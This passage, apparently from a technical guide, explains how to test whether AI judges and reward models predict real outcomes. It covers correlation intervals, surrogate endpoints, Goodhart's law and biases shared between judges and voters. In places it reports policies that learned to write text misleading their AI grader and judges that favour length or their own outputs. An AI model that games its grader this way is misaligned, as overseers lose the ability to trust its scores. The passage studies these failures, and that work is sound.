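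In the Arena experiment with nine reward models, the judges' accuracy correlated at 0.77 with the quality of their policies. The table shows how precise a Pearson correlation of 0.77 would be with different numbers of cases.

| Number of cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.35 to 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.63 to 0.86 |

With nine cases, accuracy could be an almost perfect predictor or a poor one.

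The method assumes that both variables are normally distributed and that the cases are independent random draws from the population the claim is about. The second assumption rarely holds for AI models. Six of the nine reward models came from three developers, two from each. Models from the same developer tend to be similar, so the interval probably understates the real uncertainty.

### What to resample

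The bootstrap doesn't need the assumption of normality. It recalculates the correlation each time it redraws the data, with replacement, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With several systems and many items, the developer has to decide what to redraw:

- **Items only:** would the judge rank these same systems as well on other prompts?
- **Systems only:** would it rank other systems as well on these same prompts?
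- **Both:** would it rank other systems as well on other prompts?

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested the options on automatic metrics for summaries. They split the systems and the source documents into random halves, calculated a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the metric's correlation with human ratings in the other half. The table shows how often it did over 1,000 splits, for one metric's system-level Pearson correlation.

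| Method | 58 systems | 16 systems | 25 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw documents only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Redraw systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Redraw both | 82% | 98% | 94% |
| Fisher's method | 72% | 87% | 85% |

They recommend redrawing both systems and documents, because the resulting intervals contained the other half's result closest to 95% of the time. A correct 95% interval for the true correlation would contain that result only about 83% of the time, since the result is noisy too. Redrawing both therefore gives intervals somewhat wider than necessary for the true correlation, but they suit a developer who wants to know what to expect from the next set of systems. Redrawing only the documents gives intervals that are too narrow for either purpose.

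The intervals were wide. For ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs a summary shares with a human-written one, the Kendall interval on the 16 systems ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric could have misordered anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs. With 58 systems on another dataset, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74.

The bootstrap is unreliable with very few systems. If a judge orders five systems perfectly, it also orders every redrawn set perfectly, because each set contains only copies of the same five. The bootstrap interval then runs from 1 to 1, and the 1-in-120 calculation is more informative.

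### Choosing the best of many judges

Developers often try several judge models, each with several sets of instructions, and keep the combination that best matches the outcome. If 20 judges each ordered five systems at random, there would be a 15% chance that at least one got the order exactly right and a 57% chance that at least one had a Kendall correlation of 0.8 or more. With nine systems, the best of 20 useless judges would typically have a Pearson correlation of about 0.63. Real judges tend to make similar mistakes, so picking the best of 20 inflates the result less than it would if they were independent, but the result is still likely to be too high. Frick and colleagues tried accuracy and several other predictors on their nine reward models, so the 0.77 may also be too high.

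A simple safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 judges, the threshold falls to 0.25%. A perfect ranking of five systems can't meet it, because a random ordering would be perfect 0.83% of the time. If there are enough systems, a better safeguard is to choose the judge using some of them and report its correlation on the others.

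Checking whether two judges' intervals overlap isn't enough to tell whether one judge is better, because both scored the same systems and much of the uncertainty is common to both. Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test. It puts both judges' scores on the same scale, then repeatedly swaps the two scores for each item with a probability of one half and recalculates the difference between the judges' correlations. If few of the shuffled differences are as large as the real one, the judges probably differ. In their simulations, this test detected a deliberately weakened metric more often than the bootstrap or the Williams test, a standard method in machine translation.

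System-level correlations also discard a lot of information by reducing each system to one average score and one average outcome. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proposes a measure that keeps more of it. For each pair of systems, the measure correlates the item-by-item differences in human scores with the differences in the metric's scores, then averages the squared correlations over all pairs. The result is roughly the share of human labels a developer could save by combining the metric with prediction-powered inference. The measure ranked translation metrics more stably than the usual system-level measures. However, it requires labels on some items, and because squaring removes the sign, a judge that consistently prefers the worse answer can score as well as a good one.

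### How the spread of quality changes the correlation

The same judge can have a high correlation on one set of systems and a low one on another. Suppose its scores are the systems' true quality plus random error, and correlate with quality at $r$ across a varied set. A share $r^2$ of the scores' variance then comes from quality and $1 - r^2$ from error. If the standard deviation of quality shrinks to a fraction $u$ of what it was and the error stays the same, the correlation becomes

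$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{u^2 r^2 + 1 - r^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.53 when the spread shrinks to 30% of its original size. Personnel psychologists call this range restriction. They encounter it because employers observe job performance only among the people they hire, who are usually more alike than the applicants.

The formula also applies when the spread widens. If a developer adds very strong and very weak systems until the spread triples, a correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.87, even though the judge has not improved.

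A single outlier can have much the same effect. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that outlier systems often lead researchers to falsely confident conclusions about translation metrics. In the support company's figures, the Pearson correlation is 0.98 with system E included, and Fisher's interval runs from 0.72 to nearly 1. Without E, the correlation is 0.60 and the interval runs from −0.85 to 0.99. The narrow interval is wrong because Fisher's method assumes normally distributed data, and five points with one far from the rest don't fit that assumption.

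Rank correlations depend less on how far an outlier is from the other systems, but easy pairs still raise them. A judge that guessed the order of four similar systems at random would average a Kendall correlation of 0. If the developer added two systems so bad that the judge always put them last and in the right order, the average would rise to 0.6.

Correcting a low correlation for range restriction by solving the formula for $r$ can give too high an estimate if the scores were restricted less than the correction assumes. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe an example in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. Earlier researchers had taken correction factors from studies in which employers hired people partly on their test scores, and applied them to studies of existing employees, whose scores had probably been restricted much less. After removing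 such corrections, Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimated validity of ability tests from 0.51 to 0.31. Schmidt and Hunter's estimate of 0.63 for an ability test combined with a structured interview relied on similar corrections and is probably too high.

A developer could make the same mistake with a judge. If the observed correlation is 0.53 and the developer assumes that the spread is 30% of its normal size, the corrected correlation is 0.90. If the spread is really 60% of its normal size, the corrected correlation should be 0.72. A company that only chooses between similar models doesn't need the corrected figure, because the uncorrected one describes its situation.

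### Judges compared on models of similar ability

Developers usually validate automatic evaluations on models of very different ability, then use them to detect small improvements. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by comparing the rankings from popular evaluations with Chatbot Arena's, first for all pairs of models and then only for pairs with close scores on the evaluation. The table gives Kendall correlations for three of the evaluations, each scored out of 100.

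| Evaluation | All pairs | Under 10 points apart | Under 5 | Under 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

Papers that use these evaluations typically report improvements of about two points. For AlpacaEval, a correlation of 0.20 means that the higher-scoring model also ranked higher in the Arena in only about 60% of such pairs, compared with 93% of all pairs.

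Some of this fall is inevitable because Xu and colleagues selected pairs with close scores on the evaluation, where its ordering is least certain. The Arena ranking is also less reliable for models of similar quality. But a developer who sees a two-point gain faces the same uncertainty, so the low figure is the relevant one.

Comparing each answer with answers from several fixed models may help. WildBench, another evaluation, uses three. For models less than two points apart, its combined score correlated at 0.46 with the Arena, while the correlations for single comparison models ranged from −0.43 to 0.00. These figures are imprecise because only 21 models were available, and three comparisons cost three times as much as one. Xu and colleagues found no consistent gain when they divided AlpacaEval's normal budget among several comparison models.

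Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) found in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* that the same two benchmarks could seem to agree well or badly depending on which models the researcher included. The benchmarks agreed less on models that were close together in the ranking.

### Five judges and 4,000 votes

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, November 2026), a preregistered study, shows how much can depend on the judge even when the systems and items stay the same. Han and Kim took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with one user's vote. The answers came from nine systems, which formed 33 pairs with enough votes to use. Five AI judges evaluated every comparison with the answers in both orders. Han and Kim counted a tie if a judge's choice changed with the order.

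The table shows each judge's agreement with individual votes (Cohen's kappa) and the Kendall correlation between its ranking of the nine systems and the voters' ranking. For the 23 pairs in which voters had a statistically significant preference, the last column shows how many significant preferences the judge had and how many matched the voters'.

| Judge | Kappa | Kendall | Matching preferences |
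|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

The median kappa was 0.22. The sample left out votes for a tie, so a judge's ties always counted as disagreements. Han and Kim had predicted that rankings would agree well despite poor agreement on single votes, with a median Kendall correlation above 0.8, but the median was 0.67.

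Their 95% interval for that median is 0.56 to 0.72, but they resampled only the comparisons, not the systems, so the interval applies only to these nine systems. By Fisher's method, a single judge's correlation of 0.67 over nine systems has an interval from 0.22 to 0.88. This wider interval is the better guide to how well the judge might rank nine other systems.

Without human votes, a developer might check a judge's conclusion against that of a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this with Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna. On average, 80% of a single judge's significant preferences matched the voters', compared with 90% of those that two judges shared. The whole gain came from screening out Luna's mistakes. When Haiku or Flash-Lite had to agree with Luna, seven of the eight remaining conclusions were right, but the other 15 pairs were left without a conclusion. When Haiku and Flash-Lite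 had to agree with each other, the results didn't change, because both were wrong about the same pair. Without votes, a developer couldn't tell whether requiring agreement had removed mistakes or the judges had made the same ones.

Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results. The study also lost a sixth judge after Han and Kim had seen some of the results, though they say the reason was logistical. Since the standard was what Arena users preferred, Opus and Sonnet may have ranked lower than the smaller judges because they gave more weight to correctness.

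Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce the voters' preference reliably on 22 of the 23 pairs. With up to 100 verdicts, the weaker judges still failed on some pairs (6 for Sonnet, 8 for Opus and 16 for Luna). This suggests that those judges have consistent biases, because more verdicts would have reduced random error.

The rankings alone couldn't show that the judges' disagreements with voters were anything other than random. Han and Kim simulated judges that disagreed with voters as often as the real ones did, but on randomly chosen comparisons. Every real judge's Kendall correlation fell within the range these simulations produced. Random errors can make systems of similar quality swap places, and nine systems form only 36 pairs, so reversing four more pairs is enough to lower the correlation from 0.89 to 0.67.

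The individual comparisons did reveal biases. Compared with voters, Opus scored Anthropic's systems 0.10 higher and Alibaba's 0.19 lower, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Luna scored Anthropic's 0.25 higher. Each figure is an average over at least 870 comparisons, so chance can't easily explain them. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while Opus and Sonnet both ranked it fourth.

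### Large differences that prove little

Two other studies from late 2026 illustrate the same limits, though neither tested AI judges. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of ranking models by their results on nine benchmarks for AI agents. One used each model's average score, and the other used a statistical model to remove the effects of particular benchmarks and of scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools. The study checked both rankings against four outside benchmarks, each of which included between 6 and 20 of the same models.

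The adjusted ranking agreed better than the simple average with all four benchmarks. On the benchmark with six models, its Kendall correlation was 0.87, compared with 0.33 for the simple average. But the 95% intervals for the difference between the two methods all included zero, even for this gap of 0.53. The interval for the simple average's correlation on those six models ran from −0.52 to 0.85.

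Pooling all four benchmarks gave clearer results, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.43 from 52 observations. But the same model can appear more than once among the 52, and the intervals were calculated as if every observation were independent. Hardy and colleagues also show that adding tasks may barely improve a ranking's reliability. On one web-browsing benchmark, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153, because results depended so heavily on which of two scaffolds a model used.

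A correlation can also depend on a few of the cases that make up the outcome. In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) had 12 language models forecast the effects of changes at simulated bank call centers, such as new staffing or an AI voice agent. The same models then forecast the effects of 33 real changes at various organizations. The two tests' rankings of the models had a Spearman correlation of 0.92. Excluding two of the real changes, both at one US bank, lowered the correlation to 0.73. Excluding any one model never lowered it below 0.90.

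Siddiqui and Perera resampled the real changes and got an interval of 0.50 to 0.92. This interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of changes but not from the choice of models. Fisher's method treats the models as the sample and gives 0.67 to 0.98, but it doesn't account for the choice of changes.

### Reporting the correlation

A report on how well a judge's ranking matched an outcome should include:

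- every system's average score and outcome, with standard errors, so that readers can see outliers and near ties;
- how the developer chose the systems, and which ones have the same base model or developer;
- an interval for the correlation, and whether it allows for different systems, different items or both;
- the correlation without the most extreme system, and the share of correctly ordered pairs among systems as close as the ones the developer will have to choose between;
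- how many judges, sets of instructions and outcomes the developer tried, and which of them the developer had chosen in advance;
- how well the outcome's ranking matches itself when the developer splits the outcome data into random halves.

According to a calculation in *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that learn from tables, two rankings based on separate samples of datasets disagree with each other about 1.4 to 2 times as much as either disagrees with the ranking that unlimited data would give. When the outcome is noisy, a good judge can therefore look worse than it is.

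Few developers have enough systems to get a narrow confidence interval. Estimating a Kendall correlation of 0.6 to within about 0.1 would take around 70 independent systems. A developer can add old versions and alternative configurations, but configurations of one model aren't independent, and old versions may be so much worse that they only add pairs that are easy to rank.

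## Acting on the judge's scores versus observing a correlation

A correlation between a judge's scores and user satisfaction, even one measured precisely across hundreds of systems, may not be enough to predict what happens when a developer acts on the scores. Chatbots that score higher may have more satisfied users, but training a chatbot to score higher may not make its users any more satisfied.

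A correlation between the judge's scores and outcomes across existing systems is observational evidence about the judge. To get interventional evidence, the developer uses the scores to select outputs or train a policy, then measures the outcome against a fixed baseline, such as a random choice from the same outputs or users randomly assigned to the old version.

### How capability can produce the correlation

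Suppose a judge rewards nothing but fluent writing, and users care only about correct answers. More capable models tend to be better at both:

$$\text{judge's score} \leftarrow \text{fluency} \leftarrow \text{capability} \rightarrow \text{correctness} \rightarrow \text{satisfaction}$$

Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. No arrow leads from fluency to satisfaction, but the two rise together because they share a cause, called a confounder.

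A judge that scores only fluency can predict user satisfaction that depends only on correctness, if more capable systems are better at both. For example, if fluency and correctness each equal a system's capability plus independent noise, and capability has nine times the variance of the noise, the judge's scores and satisfaction will correlate at 0.9 across systems. But one model's answers all come from the same level of capability. If fluency and correctness vary independently among those answers, keeping the highest-scoring of 16 raises fluency by 1.77 standard deviations on average and doesn't change satisfaction. Training on the scores would likewise teach the model to write more fluently without helping users.

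A developer could try to remove the confounding by adjusting for a benchmark of capability. If $r_{SY}$ is the correlation between score and satisfaction, and $r_{SB}$ and $r_{YB}$ are their correlations with the benchmark, the adjusted correlation is

$$\frac{r_{SY} - r_{SB}\,r_{YB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{SB}^2)(1 - r_{YB}^2)}}$$

In the example, the correlation correctly falls to 0 with a perfect measure of capability, but only to 0.63 with a benchmark that correlates with capability at 0.9. So a useless judge would still look fairly good. Selecting among one model's answers is a better check because it holds capability fixed.

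### Which tests act on the scores

| Test | What the judge's scores change | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a leaderboard | Nothing | Whether scores and outcomes go together across existing systems |
| Best-of-n compared with random picks | Which answers the developer keeps | The effect of selecting with this judge at this n |
| Training runs | What the policy learns | The effect of training on this judge in this setting |
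| A/B tests of changes made for other reasons | Nothing | Whether changes that raise the score also help users |
| A/B test of a policy trained on the scores | The version some users get | The effect on users of training on the scores |

A/B tests can provide evidence from acting on the judge's scores or only from observing a correlation. Random assignment shows how a change affected users, but a company that compares those effects with the judge's scores over many past tests still has only a correlation. Meta's correlation of 0.95 across ten chatbot versions was of this kind. Meta then trained policies on the score, and only then found that they had learned to say goodbye.

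The Arena experiment with nine reward models also combined intervention and observation. Training a policy on each judge was an intervention, but the correlation of 0.77 between the judges' accuracy and their policies' quality was only observed. The more accurate judges may have differed in other ways that affected their policies, so making one judge more accurate wouldn't necessarily improve the policy trained on it.

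### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

Medical researchers often can't wait for the outcome they care about, so they measure a surrogate instead. One surrogate was irregular heartbeats. Patients who had more of them were more likely to die of heart disease, so drugs that suppressed them seemed likely to save lives. The CAST trial randomly assigned 1,498 heart attack survivors to one of two such drugs or a placebo. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial was stopped early, after patients had been followed for an average of ten months, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high with the drugs as with the placebo.

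*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the arrhythmia drugs to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is correlated with better outcomes but makes the outcome worse. The same can happen with an AI judge. In an invented example, a company gives its support chatbot new instructions to sound more confident.

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
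|---|---|---|
| Replies the judge passes | 50% | 80% |
| Problems solved when the judge passes the reply | 80% | 60% |
| Problems solved when the judge fails the reply | 40% | 20% |
| Problems solved overall | 60% | 52% |

With either set of instructions, replies that the judge passes are 40 percentage points more likely to solve the problem than replies it fails. The new instructions raise the pass rate by 30 points, but the replies they produce solve fewer problems.

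In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion that rules this out. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment must carry no further information about the outcome:

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{surrogate, treatment}) = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{surrogate})$$

The chatbot example fails Prentice's standard because replies that the judge passed solved the problem 80% of the time under the old instructions and 60% under the new ones. If the old rates had held, the new instructions would have solved 72% of problems. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard very high and probably unrealistic.

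The criterion fails if the treatment affects the outcome other than through the surrogate. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) points out that it can also fail without such an effect, if something unmeasured affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose replies to easy questions score higher and help more often. A new version adds a cheerful opening, which raises every score by one point and changes nothing else. After the change, a reply that scores 8 answers a harder question than one that scored 8 before, so it is less likely to have helped.

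*Criteria for surrogate end points* shows that the paradox can occur even when the surrogate truly improves the outcome. For instance, a treatment might raise the surrogate in many people whose outcomes barely depend on it and lower it in a few whose outcomes depend on it heavily.

### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

Economists have a way to use surrogates when the real outcome takes years. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures:

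1. In historical data, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measures and people's background characteristics.
2. In a new experiment, use the model to predict each person's late outcome.
3. Subtract the untreated group's average prediction from the treated group's.

With random assignment, the estimated effect is

$$E[\mu(S, X) \mid \text{treated}] - E[\mu(S, X) \mid \text{untreated}]$$

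where $\mu(S, X)$ is the predicted outcome for someone with early measures $S$ and background $X$. The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** among people with the same background, treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** the early measures and background together meet Prentice's criterion.
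- **Comparability:** people with the same early measures and background have the same distribution of outcomes in the historical data and the new experiment.

If the historical data don't record the treatment and the experiment doesn't record the late outcome, no analysis of the two datasets can test these assumptions. In the 2025 journal version, Athey and colleagues therefore tested the method on data where they already knew the long-term effect. They treated one site of a Californian job-training experiment as new and learned the prediction from three other sites. Data from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of an estimate made directly from the nine-year outcomes.

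They also explain how a single surrogate can fail once someone designs a treatment that improves it. Clicks may predict purchases while advertisements are informative, but clickbait gets clicks without making anyone want the product. Combining clicks with time spent on the website should reduce the error. Similarly, a developer could combine a judge's score with whether the customer soon asks the same question again.

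Companies often use a simpler estimate. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes the "autosurrogate". This method takes the short-run effect on one metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, as the estimate of the long-run effect on that metric. A company makes the same kind of estimate when it expects users to benefit in proportion to a gain in the judge's score.

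The choice of surrogate matters more when a company optimizes for it. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers to treat. A rule based on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue was detectably better than the company's existing practice, but a rule based directly on revenue in the first one to six months was not.

### Calibrating a judge and auditing each policy

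In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan adapt the surrogate index to AI judges. Instead of assuming comparability, they check it for each policy, which requires a small sample of labeled answers:

1. Label some of the base policy's answers and fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into expected labels. The curve can also take account of an answer's length.
2. Convert the scores of every policy's answers and average them to estimate each policy's quality.
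3. For each new policy, label 50 to 200 answers and calculate the average of label minus converted score. If this is clearly different from zero, fit a new curve or don't report an estimate of that policy's quality.

The average in step 3 directly estimates the error in the policy's estimated quality. The check is less demanding than Prentice's criterion because it doesn't require the score to explain everything about each answer.

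They tested the method on five policies and 4,961 prompts, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5's scores as the labels. With labels on 5% of the full sample, the method ranked 99% of policy pairs in the same order as GPT-5's complete scores, at one fourteenth of the cost. Across all the sample sizes and labeling rates they tried, it ranked an average of 94% of pairs correctly, compared with 91% for the judge's raw scores.

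The method improved the estimates of quality much more than it improved the rankings. The 95% confidence intervals based on raw scores never contained the true value. After calibration, about 95% of the intervals contained it, once they also allowed for uncertainty in the fitted curve.

Three policies passed the audit: a second run of the base model, the same model with different instructions, and a larger model. A deliberately unhelpful policy failed. Its estimated quality was 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, but this did not change its rank. In a separate test on programming tasks, the audit detected that GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs by 0.065.

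GPT-5 supplied the labels, so the experiment shows that an inexpensive judge can be calibrated to a more expensive one, but not that it can be calibrated to users. None of the five policies had been trained on the judge's scores. A policy trained that way would need its own audit, and another after further training.

A small audit can also miss errors that matter. If the differences between labels and converted scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit of 100 answers estimates the average difference with a standard error of 0.02. It would usually miss a bias of 0.02, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two policies of similar quality.

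### Predicted clicks in place of real ones

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) compared a model's predictions with what real users did. Between 2013 and 2015, the website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. In 417 of the tests that Persson and colleagues analyzed, one headline was a question and the other wasn't. They had GPT-4o-mini predict each headline's click-through rate ten times and averaged the predictions. They calibrated the predictions in three ways, using real click-through rates from other tests.

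| Source of the estimate | Effect of using a question, in percentage points | Share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Predictions calibrated with a straight line | −0.056 | 48% |
| Calibrated with a random forest | −0.079 | 68% |
| Calibrated with gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |

The last two methods can fit curved relationships. Even the best estimate recovered only about two thirds of the real effect. Persson and colleagues conclude that these methods closed the gap, because the remaining differences from the real effect were not statistically significant, but the data are too imprecise to show whether calibration closed it or only narrowed it.

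Random variation in the model's answers explains part of the shortfall. It weakens the fitted relationship between predictions and clicks, so the estimated effect shrinks towards zero. Averaging several predictions reduces this problem, and most of the improvement came from the first few.

They also fitted each method to the earliest 80% of the tests and checked its average error on the rest. The straight-line method was off by 3.8 standard errors, and the other two by 1.6 and 1.4. This check can reveal a bad calibration, but a calibration that passes may still fail for a new kind of change. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes headlines as a nearly ideal case, because the changes are all short pieces of text and the outcome is a click. It also warns that a calibration may stop working when the provider updates the model.

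Upworthy showed visitors randomly assigned headlines that nobody had chosen for their predicted click-through rates. The study therefore doesn't show what would happen if an editor generated 50 headlines and kept the one with the highest predicted rate, which the model would probably have overrated.

### Why mild selection can look safe

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several mechanisms behind what is now called Goodhart's law, using a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. Three of them explain most of the failures above:

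- **Regressional:** the score is an imperfect measure of quality, so the highest scores partly reflect error. Quality improves by less than the scores suggest.
- **Extremal:** optimization pushes outputs beyond the range in which the score and quality were related.
- **Causal:** the score and quality are correlated, but raising the score doesn't raise quality. The judge that rewards fluency is an example. Gao and colleagues give another, in which informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model learns to favor length, and optimization produces longer answers that are no better.

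In the fourth, adversarial form, the policy itself manipulates the measure. The policies that learned to write text that misled their AI grader come close to this.

Best-of-n can reveal regressional error and causal problems that exist among the policy's current answers. It is much less likely to reveal extremal problems, because it only chooses among answers the policy already gives. Suppose a judge rewards length, and quality follows the invented formula $8\ell - \ell^2$, where $\ell$ is length in hundreds of words.

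| Length in words | 200 | 300 | 400 | 600 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 12 | 15 | 16 | 12 | 0 |

If the policy writes answers of 100 to 300 words, longer answers are always better in that range and best-of-n works well. Training on the same judge could push answers to 800 words, where quality is zero, and nobody could have seen this drop in the original answers.

Rare but very large errors can also make a judge's top scores misleading. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores, even though they are positively correlated overall. A small sample of ordinary outputs may contain no such errors.

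A developer can look for these problems by testing at several strengths of optimization. Under the normal model of best-of-n, if using the judge to pick from 4 answers gains 3.0 points, picking from 16 should gain about 5.1 and picking from 64 about 6.8. If the measured gains are 3.0, 4.5 and 4.2, and the shortfalls are too large to be noise, the judge's highest scores are less trustworthy than the rest.

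When the judge's scores are used for training, the developer can measure the outcome at several checkpoints and with stronger and weaker penalties for moving away from the starting policy. At least one test should involve more optimization than the planned use, because some faults, like the AI grader's, appear only after hundreds of training steps.

### When a correlation is enough

A company choosing between existing models only needs to know which one is likely to serve its users better, so it doesn't matter whether the judge rewards correctness itself or something that usually accompanies it. The correlation can still mislead if a developer trained one of the models on the same judge or a similar one, because that model may score high without the quality that usually goes with high scores.

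Observational evidence is also an inexpensive way to decide which judges are worth using in a training run. For that purpose, the correlation between scores and outcomes among one policy's answers to the same prompt is more useful than the correlation across systems. If the company then trains on the scores, it can check whether this correlation holds at each checkpoint. A fall suggests that the policy now produces answers that the judge scores less reliably.

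Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of which early measures predicted which late outcomes across many experiments. A company could keep the same kind of record for its judges. It would need to record in each entry how strongly it had optimized for the judge's scores, because a judge that worked for best-of-4 selection in ten products has still not been tested as a training signal.

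## When the judge and the outcome share a bias

A judge that rewards only fluency can predict user satisfaction because capable models are both more fluent and more often correct. A judge can also predict an outcome because the same irrelevant feature affects both. If a company tests its judge against users' votes, and the judge gives long answers higher scores while users prefer them, the scores will predict the votes even where length has nothing to do with quality. This is a form of criterion contamination, in which something irrelevant influences the outcome measure, but here it also influences the judge's scores.

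### How much of a correlation can come from length

Suppose that a judge's score $x$ and an outcome $y$ both depend a little on quality $q$ and more on length $\ell$:

$$x = 0.3q + 0.6\ell + e_x \qquad y = 0.3q + 0.6\ell + e_y$$

All the variables except the errors $e_x$ and $e_y$ have a standard deviation of 1. Quality, length and the two errors are unrelated to one another. The coefficients, which psychologists call loadings, are then also correlations, so the judge's scores correlate with quality at only 0.3. The correlation between judge and outcome is

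$$r_{xy} = \underbrace{0.3 \times 0.3}_{\text{quality: } 0.09} + \underbrace{0.6 \times 0.6}_{\text{length: } 0.36} = 0.45$$

Four fifths of the judge's apparent validity comes from length. Correcting for noise in the outcome makes the estimate worse. The repeatable part of the outcome is 45% of its variance, so the correction divides the observed correlation, which is also 0.45, by √0.45. The result is 0.67, more than twice the judge's real correlation with quality.

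The same outcome can also put judges in the wrong order.

| Judge | Loading on quality | Loading on length | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0 | 0.18 |

The third judge measures quality best and looks worst.

### Voters and judges with similar tastes

Human votes are the outcome most often used to test judges, and presentation influences how people vote. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), LMArena, the team behind Chatbot Arena, found that its ranking of models changed after it controlled for the length of answers and their formatting (headings, lists and bold text).

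AI judges often share biases. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five judge models and found a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favor of markdown over plain prose. Position bias was at most 0.04. The judges differed more over length. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers (0.24 to 0.44), Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04). If voters like long answers, a test against their votes will favor the Llama and Gemini judges for a reason unrelated to accuracy.

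A judge with no average preference can still be sensitive to presentation. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (November 2026), researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University found that GPT-4o reversed 36.6% of its choices when the answers' length changed and 39.4% when the answers were rewritten as comprehensive lists.

Some developers build the overlap in deliberately. Arena (formerly LMArena) trained a judge on millions of its users' votes, and it predicts those votes 8% to 10% more accurately than leading language models do. The judge is useful for forecasting votes, but it has learned whatever voters like, so its accuracy can't show how much of the agreement comes from quality.

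### Graders from the judge's own family

A developer who replaces the voters with an AI grader may introduce a different shared bias. Suppose a company trains a policy on the verdicts of one Claude model and then evaluates it with another. If both models favor Claude's way of writing, the policy can get higher scores from the second model just by sounding more like Claude.

*Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, September 2026) reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Some of that preference could be justified, because a strong model's answers may be better, though this is hard to tell on subjective tasks (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*). *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings to separate bias from differences in quality, and found that GPT-4o and Claude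 3.5 Sonnet still overrated their own outputs.

Other experiments have found little or no bias. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested four models on tasks where a program can check whether an answer follows the instructions. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges favored stories from their own model family only slightly. The bias evidently depends on the models and the task, so a developer should measure it for the particular judge and grader.

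### Training data from a judge's relatives

A judge can also favor a model that learned from its outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then acted as judges and compared the trained smaller models with one another.

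Write $W_{ij}$ for the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. The leakage score for models $i$ and $j$ compares each student's win rate under its own teacher with its average under both judges:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

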